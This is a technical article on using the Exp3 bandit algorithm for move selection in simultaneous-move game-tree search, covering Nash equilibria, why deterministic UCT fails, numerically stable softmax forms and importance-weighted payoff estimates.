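# Exp3 as a selection rule in game-tree search, and its convergence to Nash equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games

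## Simultaneous moves, equilibrium and why search must randomise

Exp3, short for Exponential-weight algorithm for Exploration and Exploitation, is a randomised algorithm for choosing repeatedly among a fixed set of actions when the chooser sees only the payoff of the action it took. It comes from online learning, where it is a standard method for problems in which an opponent, rather than a fixed probability distribution, determines the payoffs. Game-playing programs use it as a selection rule in tree search for games where both players move at once. The search runs a separate copy of Exp3 for each player at every position, and the two copies pick the moves to try next.

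In a one-stage game, the average play of two copies of Exp3 approaches a Nash equilibrium, up to an error that depends on how much they explore. The same is not necessarily true in a tree of many stages. The case for a randomised rule starts from a failure of the deterministic rule that most tree-search programs use.

### Matrix games and their value

In a matrix game, each player moves once. Player 1 picks a row i and player 2 picks a column j without seeing each other's choice, and a table gives player 1's payoff, a(i, j). *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2017) follows the usual convention that every payoff lies between 0 and 1 and player 2 receives 1 − a(i, j). The game is then constant-sum, but the literature calls it zero-sum because subtracting ½ from both players' payoffs makes them sum to zero without changing the best choices.

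A mixed strategy σ is a probability distribution over a player's actions; a pure strategy puts all its probability on one action. If the players use σ₁ and σ₂, player 1 expects

u(σ₁, σ₂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ σ₁(i) · a(i, j) · σ₂(j).

A best response to σ₂ is any strategy that maximises player 1's expected payoff against σ₂. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so no mixture does better than the best single action. Checking each row is therefore enough to find a best response.

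Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every finite zero-sum matrix game has a value v. Player 1 has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that keeps player 1's average payoff to at most v whatever player 1 does. A pair of such strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by doing so.

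The exploitability of a strategy is how much worse than the game's value v it does against a best-responding opponent. For σ₁ it is v minus the payoff of σ₁ against the column that minimises that payoff, and for σ₂ it is the payoff of the best row against σ₂, minus v. Experimenters often add the two, since v cancels and they can compute the sum without knowing it. *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) plots this sum as "error", *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) calls it NashConv, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) calls it the duality gap. The sum equals the total that the two players could gain by deviating, so if each strategy has exploitability at most ε, the pair is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

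### A lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors

Much of the experimental work uses one small game, a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. With player 1 choosing the row, the payoffs to player 1 are:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −25 | 50 |
| **paper** | 25 | 0 | −5 |
| **scissors** | −50 | 5 | 0 |

(Adding 50 and dividing by 100 puts them in the range from 0 to 1.)

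No pure strategy is safe here. A player who always plays rock loses 25 a round to paper, one who always plays scissors loses 50 to rock, and one who always plays paper loses 5 to scissors. To find a safe mixture, suppose player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x, y and z, chosen so that every reply earns 0. Against paper, this requires −25x + 5z = 0, so z = 5x. Against scissors, it requires 50x − 5y = 0, so y = 10x. The probabilities must add up to 1, so x = 1/16 and the strategy is (1/16, 10/16, 5/16). The remaining reply, rock, also earns 0 against this strategy, because 25 · 10/16 − 50 · 5/16 = 0.

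So player 1 can guarantee 0. The game is symmetric, since swapping the players' roles changes the sign of every payoff, so player 2 can use the same mixture to hold player 1 to 0. The value is therefore 0, or ½ on the rescaled payoffs. Paper has a large weight, even though it wins little, because it keeps the opponent from profiting by playing rock. Rock wins 50 against scissors and loses 25 to paper, so it breaks even when paper appears exactly twice as often as scissors.

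### Stacking matrices into a tree

In a simultaneous-move game, both players know the current position and choose their moves at the same time. Their choices lead either to a final payoff or to another position where they choose again. Each position is therefore a matrix game whose entries are final payoffs or further matrix games, so these games are sometimes called "stacked matrix games".

Suppose the root has two rows and two columns. Top-left ends the game with payoff 1 to player 1, top-right and bottom-left end it with payoff 0, and bottom-right leads to Matching Pennies, where player 1 gets 1 if the two coins match and 0 if they differ. Each player shows heads half the time in equilibrium, so Matching Pennies has value ½, and the root has the same value as the matrix game with rows (1, 0) and (0, ½). If player 1 plays the top row with probability p, the expected payoff is p against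 the left column and (1 − p)/2 against the right. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the whole game has value 1/3.

This is backward induction. It starts at the last positions, solves each matrix, writes the value into the matrix one level up, and continues to the root. It solves each matrix with a linear program, which chooses the probabilities σ(i) and a number v to make v as large as possible while keeping Σᵢ σ(i) · a(i, j) ≥ v for every column j. The resulting strategies are in equilibrium at every position, including those that good players would never reach. Game theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect.

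The method is exact, but its running time grows with the number of positions. Bošanský and colleagues tried it on Goofspiel, a card game in which both players secretly bid a card for a prize card. With seven cards each and a known order of prizes, plain backward induction took more than two and a half hours to go through about 32 million positions, and pruning cut the time to under three minutes. When the order of prizes is random, the seven-card game has more than 10¹¹ nodes, and the standard game uses thirteen cards. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) studies pursuit games in which both the number of linear programs and the size of the matrices grow exponentially with the number of agents. It solves only one-against-one and two-against-one chases exactly and uses search for the rest.

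An ordinary chess-style search, in which the players take turns, can give the wrong value for a simultaneous-move game because whoever moves second sees the other's choice. In Matching Pennies, this changes the value from ½ to 0 or 1, depending on who moves second, and makes the first mover's strategy pure. Bošanský and colleagues use such searches only for bounds. If both orders of play give the same value, the simultaneous game has that value too.

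How often a player must randomise depends on the game. In five-card Goofspiel with a known order of prizes, the equilibrium that backward induction found needs a mixed strategy at 321 of 18,426 positions. In one setting of Oshi-Zumo, where players bid coins to push a wrestler along a board, the count is 30 of about 258,000. But the 321 Goofspiel positions include the first, where a mistake affects every game.

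### One iteration of the search

Monte Carlo tree search avoids a full sweep of the game tree. It simulates the game many times from the current position, keeps statistics at the positions it has visited, and uses them to steer later simulations. The version for simultaneous moves is called SM-MCTS. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013) presents it as a template for which the programmer must supply the selection rule and the matching update.

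Each iteration starts with selection. At the root, player 1's rule picks a row and player 2's rule picks a column, each from its own statistics, and the search moves to the resulting position. This repeats until the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Expansion adds that position as a new node. In the rollout, the program plays from the new node to the end of the game, usually with uniformly random moves, and records the final payoff x. At each node on the path where the two rules made a choice, the update step then updates player 1's statistics for the chosen row with x and player 2's statistics for the chosen column with 1 − x. Statistics at nodes off the path do not change. If a simulation reaches the end of the game inside the tree, the search skips expansion and rollout and uses the game's actual payoff in the update.

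Each node holds two instances of the selection rule, one per player, and in the setting that Kovařík and Lisý analyse, the instances exchange only the payoffs that pass up the tree. Each instance therefore faces a bandit problem, in which it chooses an action and sees that action's payoff but not the payoffs of the other actions. This bandit problem is awkward because the payoffs depend on what the opponent's rule chose in the same iteration and on what the rules further down the tree chose, and all of those rules are still changing.

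### Decoupled UCT

The most common selection rule is UCT, "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". For each action a it keeps the number of times n(a) that it has chosen a and the mean payoff X̄(a) it obtained. With n for the total number of choices at the node, it takes the action that maximises

X̄(a) + C · √(ln n / n(a)).

The first term favours actions that have done well. The second, weighted by the constant C, is an exploration bonus that shrinks when an action is selected and grows slowly when it is not. The rule selects untried actions first. In a simultaneous-move game, each player applies the formula to its own actions and ignores which actions the opponent played alongside them, which is why the method is called decoupled UCT.

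Bošanský and colleagues give a small example with unscaled payoffs. Four simulations have tried each joint action at a two-by-two root once, with payoffs 3 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. For player 1, the means are 2.5 for top and 0.5 for bottom. The bonuses are equal, C · √(ln 4 / 2) or about 0.83C, so player 1 takes top. For player 2, who wants the payoff low, left and right have the same mean, 1.5, and the same bonus. The formula therefore does not determine player 2's move, and the program needs a tie-breaking rule. The choice of rule matters a great deal.

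After the simulations, the program must use the statistics to choose a move. Taking the action with the most visits gives a pure strategy, which cannot be an equilibrium strategy in a game like Rock, Paper, Scissors. The program can instead treat the visit counts as a mixed strategy, so an action with 30 visits out of 100 gets probability 0.3. The results below use the mixed strategy, which is the fairer test of UCT.

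UCT has a good record in practice. CadiaPlayer, a program that used it for simultaneous moves, led the annual general game playing competition from 2007 to 2009 and again in 2012. In this competition, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it. UCT is still in use, and the search built by Kumar and colleagues can use either decoupled UCT or regret matching as its selection rule.

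### How two deterministic rules fall into step

Even when an equilibrium needs a mixed strategy, a deterministic selection rule can produce the right visit counts. In the lopsided game above, a rule that repeatedly plays rock once, then paper ten times, then scissors five times matches the equilibrium proportions exactly. The problem with a deterministic rule comes from the opponent, which in a search is another copy of the same rule.

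Bošanský and colleagues show it in a game with two actions each:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 |

This game should be easy, because row a is better than row b against either column, and column A is better for player 2 against either row. The only equilibrium is therefore (a, A), with value 0. Suppose both players use UCT and break ties by taking the first action listed. They start with (a, A) and get payoff 0, then take their untried actions, (b, B), and get 0 again. Each action now has mean 0 and one visit, so the tie-break returns them to (a, A). That lowers the exploration bonus of a and A, so they play (b, B) next, and they alternate between these two pairs forever. The search never tries (a, B) or (b, A), the two entries that would show why a and A are better. Both players split their visits evenly between their two actions, and against that mixture either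 player could gain ½ per round by always playing the first action.

The same argument applies beyond this table and UCT, to any deterministic rule that both players share and any game that gives them equal payoffs whenever they choose the same action. If both players have the same record of their own actions and payoffs at some point, the rule makes them choose the same action, they receive the same payoff, and their records still match in the next round. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, prove a general lemma of this kind for identical deterministic bandit rules. In a symmetric zero-sum game with payoffs from 0 to 1, both players receive ½ whenever they choose the same action. Once their records match, their new observations would therefore be the same in plain Rock, Paper, Scissors, in the lopsided version, and in any other symmetric zero-sum game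 with three actions.

This can happen even if the players start with different actions. Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2009), in *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, first showed that UCT does not converge to an equilibrium in simultaneous-move games, using the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors as a counterexample. They list a possible run with C = 100 and payoffs between 0 and 100, in which the players at first choose different actions. After 26 joint moves, each player has chosen rock 8 times, paper 12 times and scissors 6 times, and has collected 375, 715 and 210 points from them respectively. Because their statistics are now identical, both players make the same move every time from then on and earn 50 each time. The three means drift towards 50, and the bonus evens out the visit counts until each action's share approaches 1/3.

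This strategy would be correct in plain Rock, Paper, Scissors, though only by luck, and it is poor in the lopsided game. On the scale of the table above, an opponent who always plays rock wins 25/3 a round against it on average, and one who always plays paper wins 20/3. A player who always played paper would lose at most 5. During the search, both players earn exactly the value of the game, so the problem does not show up in their payoffs.

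Shafiei and colleagues gave the players different constants, C = 100 for player 1 and C = 50 for player 2. After about a million iterations, player 1's visit frequencies were (0.07, 0.12, 0.81), mostly scissors. This mix loses about 37 points a round on average to an opponent who always plays rock. Changing the constants changes where the players settle, but the new point need not be an equilibrium.

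Random tie-breaking is a better repair. It is enough in the two-by-two game, where a tie eventually sends the players to (a, B) or (b, A) and their records begin to differ. Bošanský and colleagues report that UCT then finds (a, A) quickly. In their runs on the lopsided game, random tie-breaking brought UCT much closer to equilibrium, but UCT still did not reach it. A little randomness does not always stop the players from moving in step. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a zero-sum game, Douglas and colleagues find that two copies of the same upper-confidence rule end up in step even with random tie-breaking, under a mild condition on the exploration bonus. Ties also become rare once payoffs are noisy or take many values, so breaking them at random adds little randomness.

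A second objection to deterministic selection applies even without a twin. An opponent who can predict the rule's next choice can exploit it. In Matching Pennies, such an opponent always shows the other side of the coin, so player 1 earns 0 in every round, while the better of always heads and always tails would have earned at least ½ on average. UCT's underlying formula guarantees low regret, where regret is the payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the payoff obtained. But as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes, that guarantee assumes that payoffs come from a fixed distribution, and an opponent who adapts violates this assumption.

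Upper confidence bounds can still work when players also see the opponent's action. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) analyses a variant for this setting and proves low regret against any opponent, even one who best-responds to the learner's mixed strategy. The variant uses the structure of the whole payoff matrix, which decoupled UCT ignores. A player who records only its own payoffs for each of its actions has to randomise to protect itself.

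### Regret matching

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, is the main randomised alternative to Exp3 in this kind of search. For each action a, it keeps a running total R(a) of how much more the player would have earned by playing a than the player actually earned. It then plays each action with probability proportional to the positive part of its total, or uniformly if no total is positive. For example, totals of 6, 2 and −3 give probabilities ¾, ¼ and 0. Each search iteration reveals only one payoff, so Bošanský and colleagues estimate the payoff of each row that player 1 did not choose as the mean payoff so far for that row and the column that player 2 chose. They also mix in a little uniform exploration. Becker and Sunberg show that when the regrets are exact and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average regret after T rounds with K actions is at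 most √(K/T). They prefer regret matching to upper confidence bounds at each node because convergence in the tree requires low regret against any opponent. The search version needs a table with an entry for every joint action, whereas Exp3 needs only one running total for each of the player's own actions.

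## The Exp3 selection rule and its numerically stable form

For each action, Exp3 keeps a running total that estimates how much the player would have earned by choosing that action in every round. It chooses actions with higher totals more often but gives every action a nonzero probability. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) introduced the algorithm for a gambler choosing among K slot machines whose payoffs an adversary sets.

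Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, two of the four authors, had already designed an algorithm called Hedge for an easier problem, in which the player learns every action's payoff after each round. Hedge chooses each action with probability proportional to (1 + β)^s, where s is the action's total payoff so far and β is a positive parameter. The 1995 version of Exp3 runs Hedge as a subroutine and gives it 0 in place of the unseen payoff of each action the player did not choose. For the chosen action, it divides the payoff by the probability of choosing that action and multiplies by γ/K, where γ is the exploration parameter. The factor γ/K keeps the result between 0 and 1, as Hedge requires.

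*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) dropped the subroutine and the parameter β. Setting 1 + β = e in the 1995 version gives the 2002 version exactly. The later paper also improved the regret bound from order T^(2/3) to order √T, where T is the number of rounds. Game-tree programs use the 2002 version.

### One round of the algorithm

The player has K actions and picks γ, a number above 0 and at most 1. This also fixes the learning rate η = γ/K. Every total X̂ starts at 0, and each round has four steps:

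1. For every action a, compute the probability σ(a) = (1 − γ) · exp(ηX̂ₐ) / Σ_b exp(ηX̂_b) + γ/K.
2. Draw an action a at random with these probabilities.
3. Play a and observe its payoff u, which must lie between 0 and 1.
4. Add u/σ(a) to X̂ₐ and leave the other totals as they are.

The first term in step 1 divides a share 1 − γ of the probability among the actions in proportion to exp(ηX̂). An action whose total is 1/η higher than another's gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much of this share. The second term divides the remaining γ equally. In step 4, dividing by σ(a) compensates for the rounds in which the player chose another action and learned nothing about a, so the total is right on average.

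Auer and colleagues write the same algorithm with weights. Each action has a weight w = exp(ηX̂), which starts at 1, and step 4 multiplies the chosen action's weight by exp(ηu/σ(a)). Since σ(a) is at least γ/K and u is at most 1, u/σ(a) is at most K/γ. Multiplying by η gives an exponent of at most 1, so a single round can increase a weight by at most a factor of e.

A program can carry out step 2 in two stages. With probability γ it picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one in proportion to the weights. In both cases, step 4 must divide by the full σ(a), including the γ/K term.

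In a tree search, the payoff is the result v of a simulation, which may be on any scale. Bošanský and colleagues rescale it with u₁ = (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) for player 1 and u₂ = 1 − u₁ for player 2, where v_min and v_max are the smallest and largest possible results, which the program must know in advance. If the range is wide, rescaling can make the differences between reasonable strategies small. This happened in Goofspiel when the payoff was the margin in points instead of only a win or loss, and Exp3 learned more slowly.

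The copies of Exp3 in the tree usually share their settings because, as Kovařík and Lisý describe, the programmer fixes every parameter in advance except the number of actions. With a fixed γ, the learning rate η then varies with the number of actions at each node. In Goofspiel, players use up a card every round, so η rises from γ/13 at the start of the thirteen-card game to γ/2 when two cards are left.

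### Two rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors

In the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors, payoffs run from −50 to 50. With γ = 0.1 and K = 3, the learning rate is 1/30. All totals start at 0, so each player first chooses each action with probability 1/3.

Suppose player 1 draws paper and player 2 draws rock. Player 1 wins 25, which rescales to u₁ = (25 + 50)/100 = 0.75. Paper's total rises by 0.75/(1/3) = 2.25, and its weight becomes exp(2.25/30) = 1.078, while the other two weights stay at 1. Its new probability is

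0.9 · 1.078/3.078 + 0.1/3 = 0.349,

up from 0.333. Rock and scissors each fall to 0.326.

Player 2 receives u₂ = 0.25, so its total for rock rises by 0.75 and rock's weight becomes exp(0.75/30) = 1.025. The probability of rock rises from 0.333 to 0.338, even though rock has just lost. Payoffs between 0 and 1 never lower a total, so a bad result still raises an action's total, but by less than other actions' totals rise when the player chooses them.

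Suppose player 1 draws rock in the second round and player 2 draws scissors. Player 1 wins 50, the maximum, so u₁ = 1. The update divides u₁ by rock's current probability, 0.326, so rock's total rises by 3.07. Player 1's probabilities become 0.346 for rock, 0.338 for paper and 0.316 for scissors. Paper's probability has fallen even though player 1 did not choose it. Player 2 receives u₂ = 0, so player 2's total for scissors and probabilities do not change.

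### Why the textbook formula overflows

The formula in step 1 is convenient for proofs, but a program that follows it literally will eventually overflow, because it takes exponentials of totals that keep growing as the search runs. The largest double-precision number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so exp(x) overflows once x passes about 709.8. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) gives the corresponding limits as 88.7 in single precision and 11.0 in half precision.

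A search reaches these limits quickly. If an action's average payoff is m, its total after t visits to the node is about m · t, because the total estimates what the action would have earned in every round. The exponent is then about γmt/K, and it reaches 709.8 after

t ≈ 709.8 · K/(γm)

visits. With K = 5, γ = 0.1 and m = 0.5, this is about 71,000 visits. In five-card Goofspiel, the Exp3 search of Bošanský and colleagues ran about 54,000 iterations a second, and every iteration visits the root. The textbook formula would therefore have overflowed there after about 1.3 seconds, in an experiment that lasted 500 seconds. In single precision, it would have overflowed in under 0.2 seconds. For the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors, the same formula gives about 43,000 visits when γ = 0.1, and Bošanský and colleagues ran that game for 100 million iterations.

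Under the usual floating-point rules, an exponential that is too large becomes infinity, and so does the sum in the denominator. For the action with the highest total, the first term is then infinity divided by infinity, which is not a number (NaN), so that action has no valid probability. Any action whose exponential is still finite gets 0 from the first term and γ/K from the second. The sum can also overflow slightly earlier, while every exponential is still finite. Every first term is then 0, and the probabilities add up to γ instead of 1.

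Storing the weights instead of the totals does not prevent overflow, because the weights are the same large numbers. Counting losses instead of payoffs prevents overflow but eventually causes underflow. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (Sato and Ito, 2025) uses a version with no separate exploration term, in which each round multiplies the chosen action's weight by exp(−η · loss/probability). These weights can only shrink, so after enough rounds they all become too small for the computer to represent, and the formula divides 0 by 0.

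### Two ways to avoid overflow

Both repairs rely on the fact that the probabilities depend only on the differences between totals. For any number c,

exp(ηX̂ₐ) / Σ_b exp(ηX̂_b) = exp(η(X̂ₐ − c)) / Σ_b exp(η(X̂_b − c)),

because subtracting c from every total multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−ηc), which cancels. The number c can even be different for each action a, as long as the numerator and the denominator of the same fraction use the same c.

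Lisý and colleagues choose the largest total, M = max_b X̂_b, and use it for every action. This gives the shifted form:

σ(a) = (1 − γ) · exp(η(X̂ₐ − M)) / Σ_b exp(η(X̂_b − M)) + γ/K.

They mention the shift only in a footnote, but it is standard well outside game search. The fraction is the softmax function, which appears throughout machine learning. Blanchard and colleagues list several widely used software packages that compute it with this shift, and *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) describes the same practice for language models.

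Bošanský and colleagues choose c = X̂ₐ, the total of the action whose probability they are computing. The numerator is then exp(0) = 1, which gives the pairwise form:

σ(a) = (1 − γ) / Σ_b exp(η(X̂_b − X̂ₐ)) + γ/K.

This form comes from *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012). Both forms are cases of the same identity, so they give the same probabilities as the textbook formula in exact arithmetic. All proven results about Exp3 therefore apply to both.

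Suppose that after a long run with η = 1/30, the totals for rock, paper and scissors are 30,000, 29,970 and 29,400. The textbook formula requires exp(1000), exp(999) and exp(980), which all overflow. The shifted form requires only exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−20), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With γ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.691, 0.275 and 0.033. The pairwise form gives the same probability for paper: the sum is exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(−19) = 3.718, and 0.9/3.718 + 0.1/3 = 0.275.

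### What can still overflow or underflow

In the shifted form no exponent is above 0, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1 and cannot overflow. It can still underflow, because in double precision the exponential of anything below about −745 becomes 0. Blanchard and colleagues explain that this does no harm because the largest total contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and the missing term is negligible next to 1. In Exp3, an action whose exponential underflows still gets its γ/K. Rounding removes the exponential term from the final probability well before underflow does. If γ/K = 0.02, the term no longer changes the stored value of σ(a) once the exponent is below about −41.

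The pairwise form can still overflow, but only for actions that are far behind. If the leader's total exceeds X̂ₐ by more than 709.8/η, the exponential becomes infinite. The first term is then (1 − γ)/∞ = 0, and σ(a) = γ/K, which is correct to within rounding error. With K = 5, γ = 0.1 and average payoffs that differ by 0.2, the gap gets this large after about 177,000 visits. A program that uses the pairwise form therefore needs an exponential function that returns infinity on overflow and arithmetic that treats 1/∞ as 0. Python's standard exponential function raises an error instead.

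Underflow is a serious problem if the program stores weights instead of totals. Dividing all the weights by the largest one from time to time keeps the numbers small enough to prevent overflow, but a weight that has fallen to 0 stays at 0, since every later update multiplies it. The γ/K term would still make the player try the action, but no payoff could raise its probability again. Storing totals avoids this problem because the program can keep adding to a total even while its exponential is too small to represent. Sato and Ito recommend working with logarithms of the weights, regular rescaling or both. The logarithm of a weight is ηX̂, so a program that stores totals already works with logarithms.

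Blanchard and colleagues also compared the rounding errors of different ways to compute the softmax. The shifted formula is about as accurate as the unshifted one. A variant that avoids division, by subtracting the logarithm of the sum inside the exponential, has a worse error bound when the exponents are large or far apart compared with the number of terms. This happens in long Exp3 runs, where the exponents may be in the thousands and the number of actions is small. The resulting error is tiny in double precision, but the shifted formula is just as simple, so there is no reason to accept it.

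### The number of exponentials

The two repairs differ most in how much computation they need. To find all K probabilities, the shifted form looks up the largest total, computes K exponentials and adds them once. The pairwise form computes a separate sum of K terms for each action, so it needs K² exponentials. With 50 actions, that is 2,500 exponentials instead of 50. The search repeats this computation for both players at every node on the path. Bošanský and colleagues describe the time per node as quadratic in the number of actions for Exp3 and linear for UCT and regret matching, and they attribute the quadratic time to the stable formula.

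Only one weight changes in each round, so a program that stores the weights needs one new exponential per round instead of K, although it must then guard against the underflow problem above. It must also draw an action with probability proportional to its weight. A simple program goes through all K weights to do this, but Sato and Ito show how to avoid that with a binary tree. Each leaf holds the weight of one action, and each branching point holds the sum of the weights below it. The program draws a random number between 0 and the total weight and walks down from the top, going left if the number is smaller than the left-hand sum. Otherwise it subtracts that sum from the number and goes right. With 50 actions, the walk takes six steps. After the payoff arrives, the program updates one leaf and the sums above it.

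A second method by Sato and Ito takes constant time per round on average, regardless of the number of actions. Every K rounds, it builds a lookup table for drawing an action in one step. Between rebuilds, the program draws from the outdated table and accepts the result with a probability that corrects for the change in the action's weight. This takes fewer than 7.4 draws per round on average, provided the run is long enough for the regret bound to be nontrivial. The correction relies on weights that only shrink, so the method suits the version with losses, while the binary tree also works with payoffs. Chewi and colleagues had earlier reduced the time per round to about (log K)² in *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021), but with a regret bound twice as large.

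These methods matter for problems with thousands or millions of actions. In games with 3 to 50 actions, a single pass through the list takes little time. A search that reports its average strategy already takes K steps at each visit to add all K probabilities to a running sum. It could instead count how often it chose each action, since Lisý and colleagues prove that the two averages become equal in the long run.

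### Measured speeds

Bošanský and colleagues used the pairwise form in all their experiments. They report the following approximate numbers of iterations per second:

| Game | Actions per player at the start | Exp3 | UCT | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tron, 5 × 6 board | at most 4 | 78,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 5 | 54,000 | 190,000 | 260,000 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, random prize order | 13 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
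| Oshi-Zumo, 50 coins | 50 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The last two figures for Oshi-Zumo come from the statement that the other algorithms ran ten times as many iterations. In a pursuit game where one side had up to 16 joint moves, Exp3 ran 26,000 iterations a second and UCT ran 170,000.

Exp3 was slowest in every case, but the gap did not always grow with the number of actions. In Tron, a grid game in which both players leave a trail of walls, Exp3 was almost as fast as UCT. With 13 cards in Goofspiel, it was only a fifth slower, although the pairwise form needs 169 exponentials per player at the root. This is probably because a one-second search of such a large game builds only the top of the tree, so most of each iteration is a random rollout, which takes the same time under any selection rule.

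In five-card Goofspiel, the whole tree is soon in memory, and Exp3 runs at nearly every step of the game. An iteration passes through positions with 5, 4, 3 and 2 cards, so the pairwise form computes 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 54 exponentials per player, while the shifted form would need 14. An Exp3 iteration took about 18.5 microseconds and a UCT iteration about 5.3. If the exponentials account for the entire difference, the shifted form would reduce Exp3's time to about 8.7 microseconds, or some 115,000 iterations a second. That is twice the measured speed but still less than half the speed of regret matching, which needs only simple arithmetic. Part of Exp3's slowness in small games therefore probably comes from the algorithm itself.

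In Oshi-Zumo, the formula accounts for much more of the speed gap. At the root, the pairwise form computes 5,000 exponentials for the two players together, while the shifted form would compute 100, so switching should remove most of the tenfold difference in speed. Overflow was not a danger on the opening move. With γ = 0.8, the setting used there, and an average payoff of 0.5, the textbook formula would overflow only after about 89,000 visits, and the faster algorithms made about 25,000 in the one second allowed per move. Later positions do need protection, because players with fewer coins have fewer actions, which raises the learning rate. With ten actions, the formula would overflow after about 18,000 visits.

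All three forms give the same probabilities, so the choice between them does not affect what Exp3 achieves in a given number of iterations. Bošanský and colleagues plot their results for the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors against iterations, so those results would be the same with the shifted form. For the larger games they plot error against time, and in their head-to-head matches each program had one second per move. The pairwise form put Exp3 at a disadvantage in those experiments. In 500 seconds of five-card Goofspiel, for instance, Exp3 completed about 27 million iterations and regret matching about 130 million. Exp3 also did worst of the sampling methods in Oshi-Zumo, and they suggest its low speed as a possible reason. To the extent that they are right, the poor result is due to the pairwise formula rather than to Exp3 itself.

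## Importance-weighted payoff updates

Exp3 chooses actions by their totals X̂, so the quality of its choices depends on how accurate those totals are. Importance weighting, the division by σ(a) in step 4, makes the totals correct on average but noisy, especially for actions the player rarely tries.

### Why the estimate is right on average

Take a single round and let x(a) be the payoff that action a would earn in it. The players move at the same time, so the opponent's choice does not depend on the player's draw. Every x(a) therefore has a definite value before the draw, although the player will see only one of them. Exp3's estimate for this round is

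x̂(a) = x(a)/σ(a) if the player draws a, and 0 otherwise.

The player draws a with probability σ(a), so the expected value is

E[x̂(a)] = σ(a) · x(a)/σ(a) + (1 − σ(a)) · 0 = x(a).

This holds for every action with σ(a) above 0, and the γ/K term keeps every σ(a) above 0. Summed over the rounds, X̂ₐ is on average the total that a would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. It does not account for how an adaptive opponent might have moved if the player had always played a.

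Any unbiased estimate that uses only the chosen action and its payoff equals x̂(a) plus a correction that does not depend on the payoff and averages to zero over the player's random choice of action.

### How noisy the estimate is

The square of the estimate is x(a)²/σ(a)² with probability σ(a) and 0 otherwise, so its mean is x(a)²/σ(a). Subtracting the square of the expected value gives the variance:

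Var[x̂(a)] = x(a)²/σ(a) − x(a)² = x(a)²(1/σ(a) − 1).

With five actions and γ = 0.1, Exp3 selects each action with probability at least 0.02. If an action at this minimum would earn 0.5, its estimate is 0 in 98% of rounds and 25 in the other 2%, which averages to 0.5. The variance is 0.25 · 49 = 12.25, so the standard deviation is 3.5, seven times the payoff itself. If the action had probability 0.5, the variance would be 0.25.

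Over 1,000 rounds at probability 0.02, the player draws the action about 20 times. Its estimated total payoff should be 500, but the standard deviation is about 111. With η = 0.02, an error of that size changes the action's weight by a factor of about nine. The relative error shrinks over longer runs. After 100,000 rounds, the total should be 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,100.

The formula treats x(a) as fixed, but in a tree search the result of choosing a also depends on random moves further down. If the result has mean m and variance s², the variance of the estimate is m²(1/σ(a) − 1) + s²/σ(a). For an action with probability 0.02 that wins half its simulations and loses the rest, this gives 12.25 + 12.5 = 24.75, about twice the variance for a fixed payoff of 0.5.

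Exp3 can tolerate this noise because the estimates with the largest variances are for the actions it plays least. Multiplying each action's mean square x(a)²/σ(a) by its probability σ(a) cancels the probabilities, so the sum over all actions is Σₐ x(a)², which is at most K however small the probabilities are. The proof of Exp3's regret bound depends on this cancellation.

### Counting gains or counting losses

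Because Exp3 counts gains, a bad result can still raise the chosen action's total, as player 2's loss with rock did in the earlier example. Suppose actions A and B each have probability ½, A always earns 0.2 and B always earns 0.8. When the player draws A, A's total rises by 0.4, so A becomes more likely. When the player draws B, B's total rises by 1.6. Each action is drawn half the time, but B's increases are four times as large. On average, B's total therefore rises by 0.6 more per round than A's, which equals the difference between their payoffs.

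The alternative is to count losses, as Sato and Ito do. The loss of an action is ℓ(a) = 1 − x(a), and its estimate is ℓ(a)/σ(a) for the chosen action and 0 for the others. This estimate is also unbiased, by the same proof. With losses, by contrast, weights can only shrink, so even a good result makes the chosen action less likely unless its loss is exactly 0.

The variance of the loss estimate is (1 − x(a))²(1/σ(a) − 1). The loss estimate is therefore less noisy than the gain estimate for actions that earn more than ½, and noisier for those that earn less. At σ(a) = 0.02, the variance for an action that earns 0.9 is 39.7 with gains and 0.49 with losses. For an action that earns 0.1, the two figures swap. Both variances grow like 1/σ(a), so both estimates are still noisy for rarely chosen actions.

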